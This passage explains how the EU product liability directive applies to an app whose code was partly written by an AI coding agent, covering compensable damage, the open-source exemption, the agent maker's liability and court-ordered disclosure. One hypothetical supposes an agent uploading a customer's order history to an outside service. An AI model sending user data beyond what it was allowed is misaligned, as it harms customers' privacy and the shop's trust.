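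The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. If the shop sold an app and a faulty update deleted a customer's family photographs, she could claim the cost of recovering them. If an agent uploaded her order history to an outside service, she would probably have to rely on data protection law, because the directive doesn't count a breach of privacy alone as damage. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

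It is less clear when the maker of the coding agent would have to pay. The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, but an agent that only wrote some of the code isn't a component of the app. The shop would probably have to rely on its contract with the agent's maker to recover any money.

Once an injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The company may therefore need its records of what the agent changed and how people tested those changes long after the pull request is closed.
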